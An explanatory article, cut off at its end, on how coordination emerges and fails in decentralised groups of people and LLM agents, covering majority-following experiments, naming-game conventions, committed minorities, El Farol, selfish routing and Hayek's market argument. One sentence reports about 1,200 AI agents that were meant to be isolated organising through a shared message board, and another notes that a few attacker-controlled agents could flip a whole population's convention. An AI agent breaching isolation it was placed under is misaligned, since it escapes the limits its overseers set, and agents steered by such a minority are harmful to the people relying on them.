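# Decentralised human-AI decision systems: how coordination arises without a central controller, and how it fails

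## What a decentralised decision system is

A decentralised decision system is one in which many agents, each a person or an AI system, produce a joint outcome through their own choices, and no agent sets the choices of the others. Examples include a second-hand market and a crowd of social media users whose choices together make one story famous and leave another unnoticed. Economists and sociologists worked out much of the theory for groups of people. AI systems now take part in the same markets, networks and panels, and Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-machine social systems* that nobody can deduce the outcomes of these mixed systems from the behaviour of the humans or the machines alone.

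A decentralised decision system has many choosers, each with only part of the relevant information, and the outcome depends on all their choices, so no single chooser sets it. Partial information has a precise meaning in economics. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) calls a process "informationally decentralized" when each consumer or firm at first has information only about its own preferences, technology or resources. The members must then exchange messages to reach a goal such as efficiency, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

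*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the opposite, centralised case, in which an AI agent called the orchestrator breaks a job into sub-tasks, assigns them to specialised agents and combines the results. Messages pass between the orchestrator and the specialists. The specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor plan from the orchestrator damages all the work that depends on it.

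Many real systems are partly centralised and partly decentralised. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, place systems on a scale from 0, where a central planner keeps the whole task, to 1, where the agents organise the work among themselves. In between, a coordinator splits the task and sends each piece to a centralised or a decentralised team with a set probability. They tested fifteen points on the scale with the same five agents. In five of six test settings, some intermediate point had a higher average accuracy than both ends. This result should be discounted somewhat, because there were thirteen intermediate points and only two ends, with two or three repeats, and the best of thirteen noisy averages will tend to look good. The study does show that the choice between centralised and decentralised is often a matter of degree.

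### Agents, signals and equilibrium

An LLM agent is an agent whose choices come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce text. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the agent as running in a loop. The model reads a record of what the agent has done and observed so far, reasons about it, and picks the next action, typically a call to a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter. The result goes into the record and the loop starts again. Two agents that run on the same model can choose differently because their records differ.

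A private signal is evidence that only one agent holds. For example, a nurse may have seen a patient stumble, or a buyer's agent may have the information that its owner would pay $80 for a bicycle. Signals can be wrong, and much of what follows depends on how often they are right and whether different agents' signals are wrong on the same occasions.

An equilibrium, in the standard definition named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If everyone else drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so one situation can have several, and which one a group reaches may depend on history or luck. An equilibrium need not be good for its members or rest on a true belief.

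### What passes between the members

Decentralised systems differ in what each member learns about the others before choosing. In a market, members respond to prices and offers. In a network, they see their neighbours' choices or opinions. In an ensemble, they judge without exchanging information, and a fixed rule such as a vote or an average combines the results.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, ran a small human-AI market among its own staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee then got a Claude agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, without human intervention once trading began. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. No central planner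 decided who got which item. Each agent started with information about its own owner's wishes and learned about the others' through offers and counteroffers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices can in this way stand in for knowledge that no planner could collect.

A social media platform on which people and automated accounts follow one another is a network. Each user sees and reacts to the posts of some others, and is visible to their own followers. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) defines the usual terms. The agents are nodes, the connections between them are edges, and a node's degree is its number of connections. In a lattice, each node connects only to a few near neighbours; in a fully connected graph, every node connects to every other; in a scale-free network, a few hubs have most of the connections. Networks made up only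 of LLM agents work the same way. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes agents that pass work directly to one another, each deciding where to send it next based on its own abilities and what it has observed.

If two doctors and an AI system read the same scan separately and their clinic adopts the majority reading, the three form an ensemble. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger example, a three-month forecasting tournament that compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with forecasts from 925 people and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The paper also reports that an average of human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

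Markets and ensembles can both produce a single number, but Chen and colleagues point to a difference in incentives. An ensemble takes whatever forecasts its members happen to have, while a market pays people who find out something the price does not yet reflect, so it can also change which forecasts are worth making. In practice the two arrangements mix, since traders watch other traders as well as prices.

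Engineers sometimes use "decentralised" more narrowly. Kim and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by who sends messages to whom, a scheme that has no category for markets. They call a system "decentralised" only if its agents debate directly with one another, and "independent" if its agents work alone and report to an aggregator. Both kinds are decentralised in the wider sense, because many agents make choices and none is in command.

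### Three tasks that people run together

Tsvetkova and colleagues define coordination as the problem of choosing the same as others, or in some cases differently from them. For example, people adopting a common standard need to make the same choice, while people who want to avoid a crowd need to choose differently. Any outcome that meets that need will do. LLM agents can coordinate without instructions. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) cites earlier work in which populations of identical LLM agents converged on shared names for things, where any other shared name would have worked just as well.

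Information aggregation is the task of combining what different agents know into one estimate, price or decision. There is a correct answer, and the group can miss it even if all its members agree. Error correction is the further task of noticing that an outcome is wrong and undoing it.

A group can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose five hikers reach a fork where one path leads to the hut. Each has a private signal, such as a half-remembered map or a glimpse of smoke. Three of the signals point left, which is correct, but the hiker who speaks first has a signal pointing right, and the others follow because they would rather stay together than argue. The group has coordinated fully, since all five are on one path, but it has failed at aggregation, because it used only one of its five signals when together they favoured the correct path. If each signal is correct 70%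 of the time, independently of the others, a group that always follows its first speaker reaches the hut 70% of the time. A majority vote would also keep the group together, and would get it to the hut about 84% of the time. Neither figure measures error correction, which here means whether the hikers turn round when the path starts to lead downhill.

Network researchers have studied a general version of the hikers' problem. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, the most replicated result in this research is that connected groups reliably reach consensus, but the consensus tracks the truth only when influence is sufficiently dispersed. If a few prominent members have most of the influence, the same mutual adjustment that produces consensus entrenches their mistakes, so agreement is poor evidence that a group has pooled what its members know.

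Error correction tends to be missing for a different reason, which is that it may be nobody's job. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that decentralisation alone doesn't make any LLM agent responsible for verifying outcomes or recovering from failures. It proposes making each agent that delegates a piece of work answerable for that piece, so that many agents each supervise a small part of the work instead of one agent supervising all of it.

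Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, against 4.4-fold where an orchestrator checked the work. These estimates come from the text the agents generated and measure extra work caused by coordination failures, but counted in failed tasks, the amplification over a single agent was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents also couldn't cancel one another's mistakes by voting, because the aggregator only joined their answers together. The results therefore apply more to unchecked parallel work than to ensembles with a sensible combining rule.

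### Hard cases

"Central controller" can mean someone who sets the others' choices, someone who writes the rules, or someone who decides what the others see. Only the first is ruled out by the definition of a decentralised system. The other two are common in decentralised systems and strongly affect the outcome.

**A market with an automated market maker.** An automated market maker is a formula that is always available to trade. It raises its price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale. Everyone trades with it, so it is at the centre of every transaction, but it has no discretion because the traders' orders determine its price. Hurwicz's lecture distinguishes a mechanism, which consists of the moves open to the players and a function from those moves to outcomes, from the players' choice of moves. The formula is part of the mechanism, so a market that uses it has no central controller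 of choices.

A decentralised market still has a central party that writes its rules and can change the outcome without giving anyone an order. Chen and colleagues simulated markets in which a sponsor paid a monitor to supply evidence. When the sponsor paid for each report instead of for new evidence, repeated reports filled the record, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Rules also need someone to enforce them. Hurwicz denies that an equilibrium enforces itself, since a player who cannot gain from any legal move may still gain from an illegal one. A decentralised market therefore usually has some body that holds the stakes and pays the winners. If the market maker is a learning system that adjusts its quotes for profit, it becomes one more agent in the market, with unusual power over the price but no control over what others decide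 to trade.

A platform whose ranking everyone sees can fail the condition of dispersed influence even though every user clicks freely. Tsvetkova and colleagues leave recommender systems out of their review, as background infrastructure and not social actors. That is reasonable as far as choices go, because users still decide for themselves what to buy, read and believe. But according to *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), the power to decide "what each agent sees" is a mark of the central orchestrator in LLM systems, and a platform's ranking has a large share of that power. In network terms, it is a hub with an edge to every user. If it sorts items by past popularity, early clicks steer later ones, and Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which such influence produced self-reinforcing and unpredictable group patterns.

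An agent can become a group's organiser without being appointed. In the simulated flocks of *Emergence and Collapse of Leader-Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (2026), all agents follow identical rules, but some come to lead because their histories differ, so the role is not tied to any particular agent. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of incidents with autonomous AI agents, describes agents that came to direct their peers. The peers accepted temporary delegation, but the study found no evidence that the organisers could enforce their commands.

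A group with an influential organiser remains decentralised as long as its members can ignore the organiser or turn to another. The organiser becomes a controller once members can no longer refuse, or lose access to the information they would need to act alone.

Whether an organiser helps is a separate question. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM agents that each hold part of the data, counts an agent as a leader if it receives over 50% more messages than the group's average. On the hardest tasks, no run with such a leader succeeded, compared with 33.3% of runs without one. The paper attributes this to the leader receiving more data than it could handle. However, the comparison is observational, and agents might also send their messages to one agent because a run is already going badly. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers over 25,000 task runs, found that LLM agents formed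 hierarchies spontaneously. They did best when they took turns in a fixed order and chose their own roles, performing 44% better than with full autonomy and, in a test with 16 agents, 14% better than under central coordination. The fixed order is a centrally imposed rule, but the agents still decide who does what.

In the run of Project Deal that led to real exchanges, every agent was a copy of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The agents still formed a market, because each had a different owner, different goods and different instructions. The market had no controller while it ran, but one developer had shaped all the agents in advance and could change them all with a single update, so all their choices had a common cause.

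How much that matters depends on the task. Different owners may supply enough variety for trade, but the lack of variety is a serious defect for aggregation. If a thousand copies read the same evidence and return the same verdict, the group learns roughly what it would have learned from one copy. Chen and colleagues therefore count agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. Monoculture is the wider condition in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models and fail together without copying one another. Copies with different private signals can still add to what the group knows, as long as the shared model does not misread all of those signals in the same way.

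## Agreeing on one option and dividing up the work

Coordination can require people to make the same choice, which is a matching problem, or different choices, which is a differing problem. Colleagues who want to hold a video call have a matching problem because they must all open the same program. Six people bringing food to a picnic have a differing problem because bread is a reasonable choice for each of them, but the picnic fails if all six bring it.

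Similarity makes it easier for agents to agree on one option but harder for them to divide up work. If all members of a group have the same information and apply the same rule to it, they will all make the same choice, so they agree at once but cannot take on different tasks. Copies of one language model come close to this case, so one would expect a similar pattern. The experiments only partly support this, since some models cannot maintain agreement once the group grows.

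### Focal points and conventions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had no way to arrange it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but people expected the other person to think of the station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. What counts as focal depends on a shared background. His respondents lived in New Haven, whose trains arrive at Grand Central.

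In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect the others to follow it, where each prefers to conform if the others do, and where a different regularity would have worked too. He also required that everyone knows all this and knows that the others know it. Driving on the right is an example. Unlike a focal point, which can help strangers coordinate the first time they meet, a convention rests on what people have done before. Experiments with LLM agents can show that a shared regularity has appeared, but they don't establish that the agents hold the expectations about one another that Lewis's definition requires.

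### Majority force

Agents with no focal point and no past to draw on can still reach agreement by watching one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested this with groups of LLM agents choosing between two options with meaningless names, k and z. Each group started evenly split. The program then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and the options they currently supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent did not see its own current choice and had no memory of earlier steps. The prompt called the other agents "friends" but included no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. A run ended when everyone supported the same option or after about ten turns per agent.

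The names had to be meaningless because the models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No" whatever the others supported. A slight preference remained even with letters, which the researchers removed by swapping the two names at random between steps.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and those running on Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time.

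To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. Let m be the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second, so that m is 0 at an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at 1 and −1. The number β (beta) is the majority force. With β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent joins the larger camp, even when that camp's lead is small.

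In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m = 0.2. If β = 2, then βm = 0.4, tanh(0.4) is about 0.38, and P is about 0.69. An agent that copied a random member of the group would join the larger camp with probability 0.60. The agent with β = 2 does so more often, so on average the lead grows. With β = 0.8 the probability would be only 0.58, and the lead would shrink towards an even split. The dividing line is β = 1, below which any chance lead fades and no lasting majority forms.

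Above β = 1, the lead grows until it reaches a self-sustaining level, the value of m that solves m = tanh(βm). For β = 2 that value is about 0.96, which puts about 98% of the agents in one camp. Whether the rest join them depends on group size. In a nearly unanimous group, an agent still picks the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β), or just under 2% when β = 2. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which drops below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing the size of random fluctuations with the remaining distance to unanimity. For 50 agents the threshold is 1.96, so a majority force of 2 is just enough. For 1,000 agents it is 3.45, and a group with β = 2 would keep about 20 dissenters. Such a group would become unanimous only through a very rare fluctuation, and the expected wait grows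 exponentially with group size.

The same equations describe a magnet in the Curie-Weiss model, a standard simplified model in physics. Each atom's spin points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others, while heat flips it at random. A large β corresponds to a low temperature. Below a critical temperature the spins line up and the material becomes magnetic, and above it they point up or down at random. The researchers could therefore use existing results from physics, such as how long a group should take to agree. The parallel does not explain why a language model follows majorities.

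Larger groups find it harder to agree for two reasons. The threshold (ln N)/2 rises with N, and for most of the models β falls as the list of other agents gets longer. The largest group that can agree is the one at which β equals the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. When 150 Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree in another simulation, the researchers split them by the option they supported and started each part afresh. The parts kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One part of 25 agents agreed quickly.

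The limits depend on a strict standard, under which a group of 1,000 has failed even if 980 members choose the same option. Agreement of 98% might be enough for adopting a file format, but it might not be for two halves of a software system that must fit together exactly.

*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under the title *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The critical group size grows "exponentially" with a model's language capabilities in the abstract of the 2025 version, but "rapidly" in the published abstract. The more cautious word seems right, because the exponential curve was fitted to no more than eight models. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says that all the models followed the same law. That is also a little too strong, because the formula in the 2025 version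 does not fit GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went somewhat against small majorities.

All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them with several newer generations, so the specific limits describe systems that few people now use. The title's comparison with humans is also loose, because it compares the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain, usually put at 150 to 200 or a little more. No humans took part in the experiment, and a crowd of people choosing between k and z might do better or worse than that estimate.

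The task had no right answer, so agents could succeed only by agreeing. Following the majority on a question that does have a right answer is herding, which can lead a whole group into error. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation but do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. Real cooperation would also require agents to divide work, understand what others know and resist a mistaken majority.

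### Conventions without a view of the whole group

Each agent in that experiment sees what all the others have chosen, but greetings and slang spread among people who meet only a few others at a time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied LLM agents under this restriction in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. The program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's pick. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent has a record of its last five meetings. The prompt does not mention the larger group, and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair.

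Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter with all four models in the study, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. At first the agents used many letters and most meetings failed. Once one letter became slightly more common, agents that used it succeeded more often and kept using it, and the other letters soon fell out of use.

Groups of 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed. This suggests that the limits of 30 or 80 agents come from the set-up used by De Marzo and colleagues, in which an agent without memory or reward reads one long list, rather than from a general limit on how many LLM agents can share a convention.

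Some letters on the list won far more often than others, partly because individual agents preferred them. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, agents with no memory overwhelmingly picked A, and the group always settled on it. A works much like one of Schelling's focal points, although the agents need not have reasoned about what their partners would pick.

Groups also favoured particular letters when their members, tested alone, did not. In a simpler game with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After one meeting, agents almost always kept a letter that had worked and switched from one that had failed, whichever letter it was. By the third meeting, they had begun to favour M. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed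 with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Such differences raised the overall share of M to 56%, later meetings reinforced it, and the group tended to settle on M. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias, because it appears only after particular histories of success and failure.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) followed this up with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". For every memory an agent could have, they recorded how likely the model was to choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. The simulations closely matched their direct runs with LLM agents. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' individual preference, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. For example, single Llama agents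 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents' preferences were nearly identical across the four models.

Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, early luck can decide which word wins. Beyond a certain size, the same word won every time the group reached agreement. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. An operator who tests ten agents and then deploys ten thousand may therefore consistently get a different outcome from the one seen in testing. The results show that a group's preference can differ from its members' preferences, but not that such groups would treat people differently, because the words were only labels in a game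 with no other content. Flint and colleagues make the same distinction.

### Committed minorities

When everyone follows a convention, nobody has a reason to change, but a few agents who refuse to follow it can sometimes overturn it. These agents, called a committed minority, always choose the alternative. An agent that follows the convention fails to coordinate whenever it meets a committed agent, and once its memory contains enough of these failures, it tries the alternative. If there are few committed agents, these attempts remain isolated. Above a critical share, agents trying the alternative meet one another, succeed with it and keep using it, and the whole group switches.

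Theoretical models put the share of committed members needed to overturn a group's convention between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with human groups found about 25%. Ashery and colleagues found much more variation among LLM agents. In one case, with Llama 3 70B, 2% was enough, while Llama 2 70B needed as much as 67%, a majority. The groups that tipped at 2% had 48 members, so a single committed agent changed the convention for all the others. With Llama 3.1, groups that started from the less favoured letter sometimes switched to the other one without any committed agents.

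The critical share depends on which convention the minority is attacking, because it takes more agents to dislodge the letter that a group would probably have chosen anyway. The extremes of 2% and 67% also come from somewhat different tests, since the Llama 3 70B agents remembered three meetings and the others five. A shorter memory probably makes tipping easier, because fewer failures are needed to fill it. Even so, the human figure of 25% is a poor guide to how stable the conventions of LLM agents are. Ashery and colleagues also point out that an attacker who controls a few agents could use them to change what all the others do.

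### Dividing up tasks

To divide up work, agents need to choose different tasks. Suppose ten agents face ten tasks and each picks one at random. The chance that nobody picks a given task is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so on average three or four tasks go undone while others have two or more agents. Careful reasoning can make matters worse. If all ten agents work out that the same task is the most urgent and pick it, nine tasks go undone.

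To divide up work, agents need something that makes their choices differ. A convention can do this if the agents differ in some visible way, such as by number, so that agent 1 takes task 1, agent 2 takes task 2, and so on. Choosing in turn also works if each agent can see which tasks the earlier ones took, which may partly explain why the LLM agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* did best with a fixed order. Organisers that nobody appointed can also hand out the work. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another organised themselves through a shared message board, and coordinators emerged among them, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

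### The El Farol bar problem

The best-known differing problem is based on a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, used it to show the limits of deduction as a model of how people decide. In the version on Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, the bar fits about 60 people comfortably, and each of a hundred people wants to go only if 60 or fewer will be there. They decide separately, so each has to forecast how many of the others will come.

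Suppose they all use the same forecasting rule, such as "attendance will be the same as last week". If 40 people came last week, everyone forecasts 40 and all hundred go. The next week everyone forecasts 100 and nobody goes. The week after that everyone forecasts 0 and the bar is packed again. Attendance averages 50, which would be a comfortable crowd, but the bar is always either packed or empty. A cleverer rule does not help if it still gives everyone the same forecast. Everyone goes if the forecast is 60 or fewer and stays home if it is higher, so the forecast is always wrong.

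Arthur concluded that no single forecasting method can be correct. People have to use different methods, drop those that fail and keep those that have worked lately. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), he explains why a balance should result. If 70% of the forecasts in use were above 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come on average. The high forecasts would then prove wrong and those close to 30 would prove right, so people would switch to the low ones. The abstract of the working-paper version, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), adds that individual beliefs keep changing, while the mix of beliefs across the group converges to a stable pattern.

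Random choice can replace varied forecasts, though imperfectly. If each person goes with probability 0.6, attendance averages 60 but exceeds 60 on about 46% of nights. If each goes with probability 0.55, overcrowding falls to about 13% of nights, but some seats stay empty. A rota naming 60 people for each Thursday would work better than either, but somebody would have to draw it up or the group would have to develop a convention for it.

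Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem in 1997, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. In their Minority Game, players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Traders who want to buy before the crowd and drivers looking for the empty road face roughly this problem. If a hundred drivers ask the same AI model which road will be empty and all get the same answer, they are again relying on a single forecasting rule.

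### Two roads and the price of anarchy

Bad forecasts cause the waste at El Farol, but a group can also waste effort when every member forecasts perfectly. The economist Arthur Pigou showed this in 1920 with an example of two roads between the same two places. One road always takes an hour. The other is short but narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver has a reason to take the wide one. In equilibrium, all of them take the narrow road (x = 1) and travel for an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. Nobody would be worse off, and the average would fall to 45 minutes. The lecture notes from Georgia Tech confirm that no other split does better. Without some outside pressure, though, this split would not last, because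 each driver on the wide road would save time by moving to the narrow one and would ignore the delay this causes to those already there.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that 4/3 is the upper limit for road networks of any size or layout, provided the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. In such networks, the lack of a controller can increase total travel time by at most a third.

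The 4/3 guarantee depends on travel time rising in a straight line with traffic. If the narrow road instead takes x to the power of 10 hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams. In equilibrium everyone still takes it and travels for an hour. The best split puts about 79% of drivers on it, for an average of 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. Real roads and computer networks tend to jam suddenly, so the 4/3 figure is not very reassuring for them.

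Adding a road can make every driver's journey longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a case in 1968 in which drivers choose between two routes, each made up of a wide stretch that takes an hour and a narrow stretch that takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers using it. Half the drivers take each route, and everyone needs an hour and a half. Then the city builds a short link, which takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow stretches instead of the wide ones. Everyone does this, and the journey now takes two hours. No driver can shorten it by changing route alone, but everyone would save half an hour if the city closed the link.

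A toll can correct the overuse of the narrow road in Pigou's example. Somebody has to set the toll, but drivers still choose their own roads. If the toll equals the value of half an hour of a driver's time, drivers split evenly between the two roads. They are better off only if they get the money back in some form, because those on the narrow road pay a toll worth exactly the time they save.

### Slightly random bots

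Agents that each improve their own position can also get stuck. For example, four houses stand in a row, and each owner wants a different colour from their neighbours, but only red and blue paint are available. The houses are now red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash, but if either owner repaints, that house will clash with the one on its other side instead, so neither gains by changing and the clash remains. If the second owner repaints anyway, with no immediate benefit, the first owner then has a reason to switch to blue, and the row becomes blue, red, blue, red, with no clashes.

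*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) tested whether such moves help groups of people. The experiment placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Everyone chose one of three colours and could see only the colours of their direct neighbours. Each group had five minutes to eliminate all clashes, and its members earned more if they finished sooner. In most sessions, three bots took the places of three people. These bots predated LLM agents by years and followed a few fixed rules. They normally picked a colour that reduced clashes with their neighbours, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time.

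All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with three bots that chose at random 10% of the time, placed in the best-connected positions, solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103.1 seconds. Bots with no randomness removed clashes around them but made the people nearby more rigid, so the remaining clashes lasted longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled everyone. The 10% bots reduced clashes even between people not connected to a bot, apparently because they made the people around them a little more willing to experiment. They were as effective as fixing three positions to their colours in a known solution, although the bots used only local information. The benefit was greatest in networks with few possible solutions.

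Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from the all-human groups, and that difference (p = 0.015) would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. But a test across the whole curves also found a difference, and solution times were similar in a further experiment with 340 new players who knew about the bots. The evidence that a little randomness helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) extends the finding to groups without humans.

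Randomness thus has opposite effects in the two kinds of problem. It kept groups from fully agreeing in the experiments on majority force, but in the colouring game, a little randomness in a few players' choices freed a group that was stuck even though all its members were behaving sensibly.

### When seeing more makes a group worse

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested whether it helps to let agents see more of what the others are doing. Ten identical LLM agents played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own past and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the total attendance in a game about going to a bar. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past choices, up to the maximum of 90, where every agent sees all the others' choices. The agents could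 not send messages.

More links helped in two of the games. In one, the agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target, and their total error was about a third lower with all 90 links than with none. In the other, an agent could pay to try an unknown option that might be better for everybody, and one agent's discovery helped all who could see it. In a third game, which rewarded unanimous cooperation, the number of links made no clear difference because the agents did well regardless.

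In the other three games, more links tended to hurt. In one, a public-goods game, each agent could put up to 20 tokens into a common pool, which was multiplied by five and shared equally. Each token contributed therefore brought the group five tokens but returned only half a token to the agent that gave it. Group earnings fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with every possible link, because the agents copied one another's low contributions.

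Another game was a version of El Farol. Agents earned 10 points for going to the bar if at most six of the ten went, lost 2 if seven or more went, and earned 1 for staying home. Their score was 192 with no links, rose slightly with a few links, and then fell to 125 with all 90. Both 192 and 125 are poor scores, given that ten agents who stayed home every night would have scored about 128 and a perfect rota would have scored about 820. Agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do. When they all see the same crowd, they all avoid it together, much as Arthur's hundred people do when they share one forecast.

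Ilami and Heydari explain the pattern by saying that observation ties the agents' choices more closely together and spreads whatever behaviour is already common. More visibility therefore helps when that behaviour is good for the group and hurts when it is good only for the individual. This is hard to apply because the rules of a game do not determine which behaviour will spread. In the public-goods game, agents could in principle have copied generosity from one another, and with a different model they might.

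The evidence comes from a single small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with 12 runs per condition. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to ordinary settings. Only one of the six games required agents to spread out. The pattern across games had a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible when comparing three games with three others. Still, the mechanism behind the El Farol result does not depend on the model, since agents that see the same things and reason the same way will crowd the same places.

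## How markets allocate goods without a planner

Allocating goods is harder than spreading ten agents over ten tasks, because it matters who gets what. If a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bicycle and its owner would sell it for as little as $50, a sale creates a gain of $30, and the price determines only how they split it. Selling the bicycle to someone who would pay at most $55 creates a gain of only $5. A good allocation moves goods from the people who would sell them for the least to the people who value them most, but at the start nobody has a list of who those people are.

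### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic explanation of how a market can allocate goods without a planner. Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people who cannot pass it to a central authority in time and in usable form, but that each of them can learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else's circumstances.

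The scattered knowledge Hayek described was knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. He did not include scientific knowledge, which he granted a body of well-chosen experts might hold best. One objection is that much less of this local knowledge is private than in 1945. A booking system now records which ships have room, and a large retailer can track its stock in thousands of shops. The premise that knowledge is scattered holds up better for people's wants, since a record of past purchases does not show what someone would pay for something they have never been offered.

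Hayek thought a planner could not collect such knowledge because circumstances keep changing and planners have to work with statistics. Statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. The economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve a planned economy's equations faster than a market could find the right prices by trial and error. Computers are far faster now, but speed removes only part of the difficulty. A factory manager who wants a generous allocation of tin has a reason to overstate the factory's needs, and a faster computer does not remove that reason. Buyers in a market also have a reason to mislead, because they gain by hiding how much they would pay.

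Hayek used tin to illustrate what prices do. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and users all over the world economise or switch to substitutes, most of them without learning what happened. Hayek found it significant that the cause does not matter to them, but sometimes it does. A canning company deciding whether to rebuild its factory for aluminium needs to know whether the shortage will last a month or a decade, and it cannot tell that from today's price. Prices also leave out harms to others, such as the delay that each driver on Pigou's narrow road causes the rest. Hayek conceded that prices work less well when they are slow to change, and that people's adjustments to them are probably never perfect.

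Hayek's premises, even if all true, do not explain how traders who know only their own circumstances arrive at the right price. Economists have studied that question in the laboratory.

### The double auction

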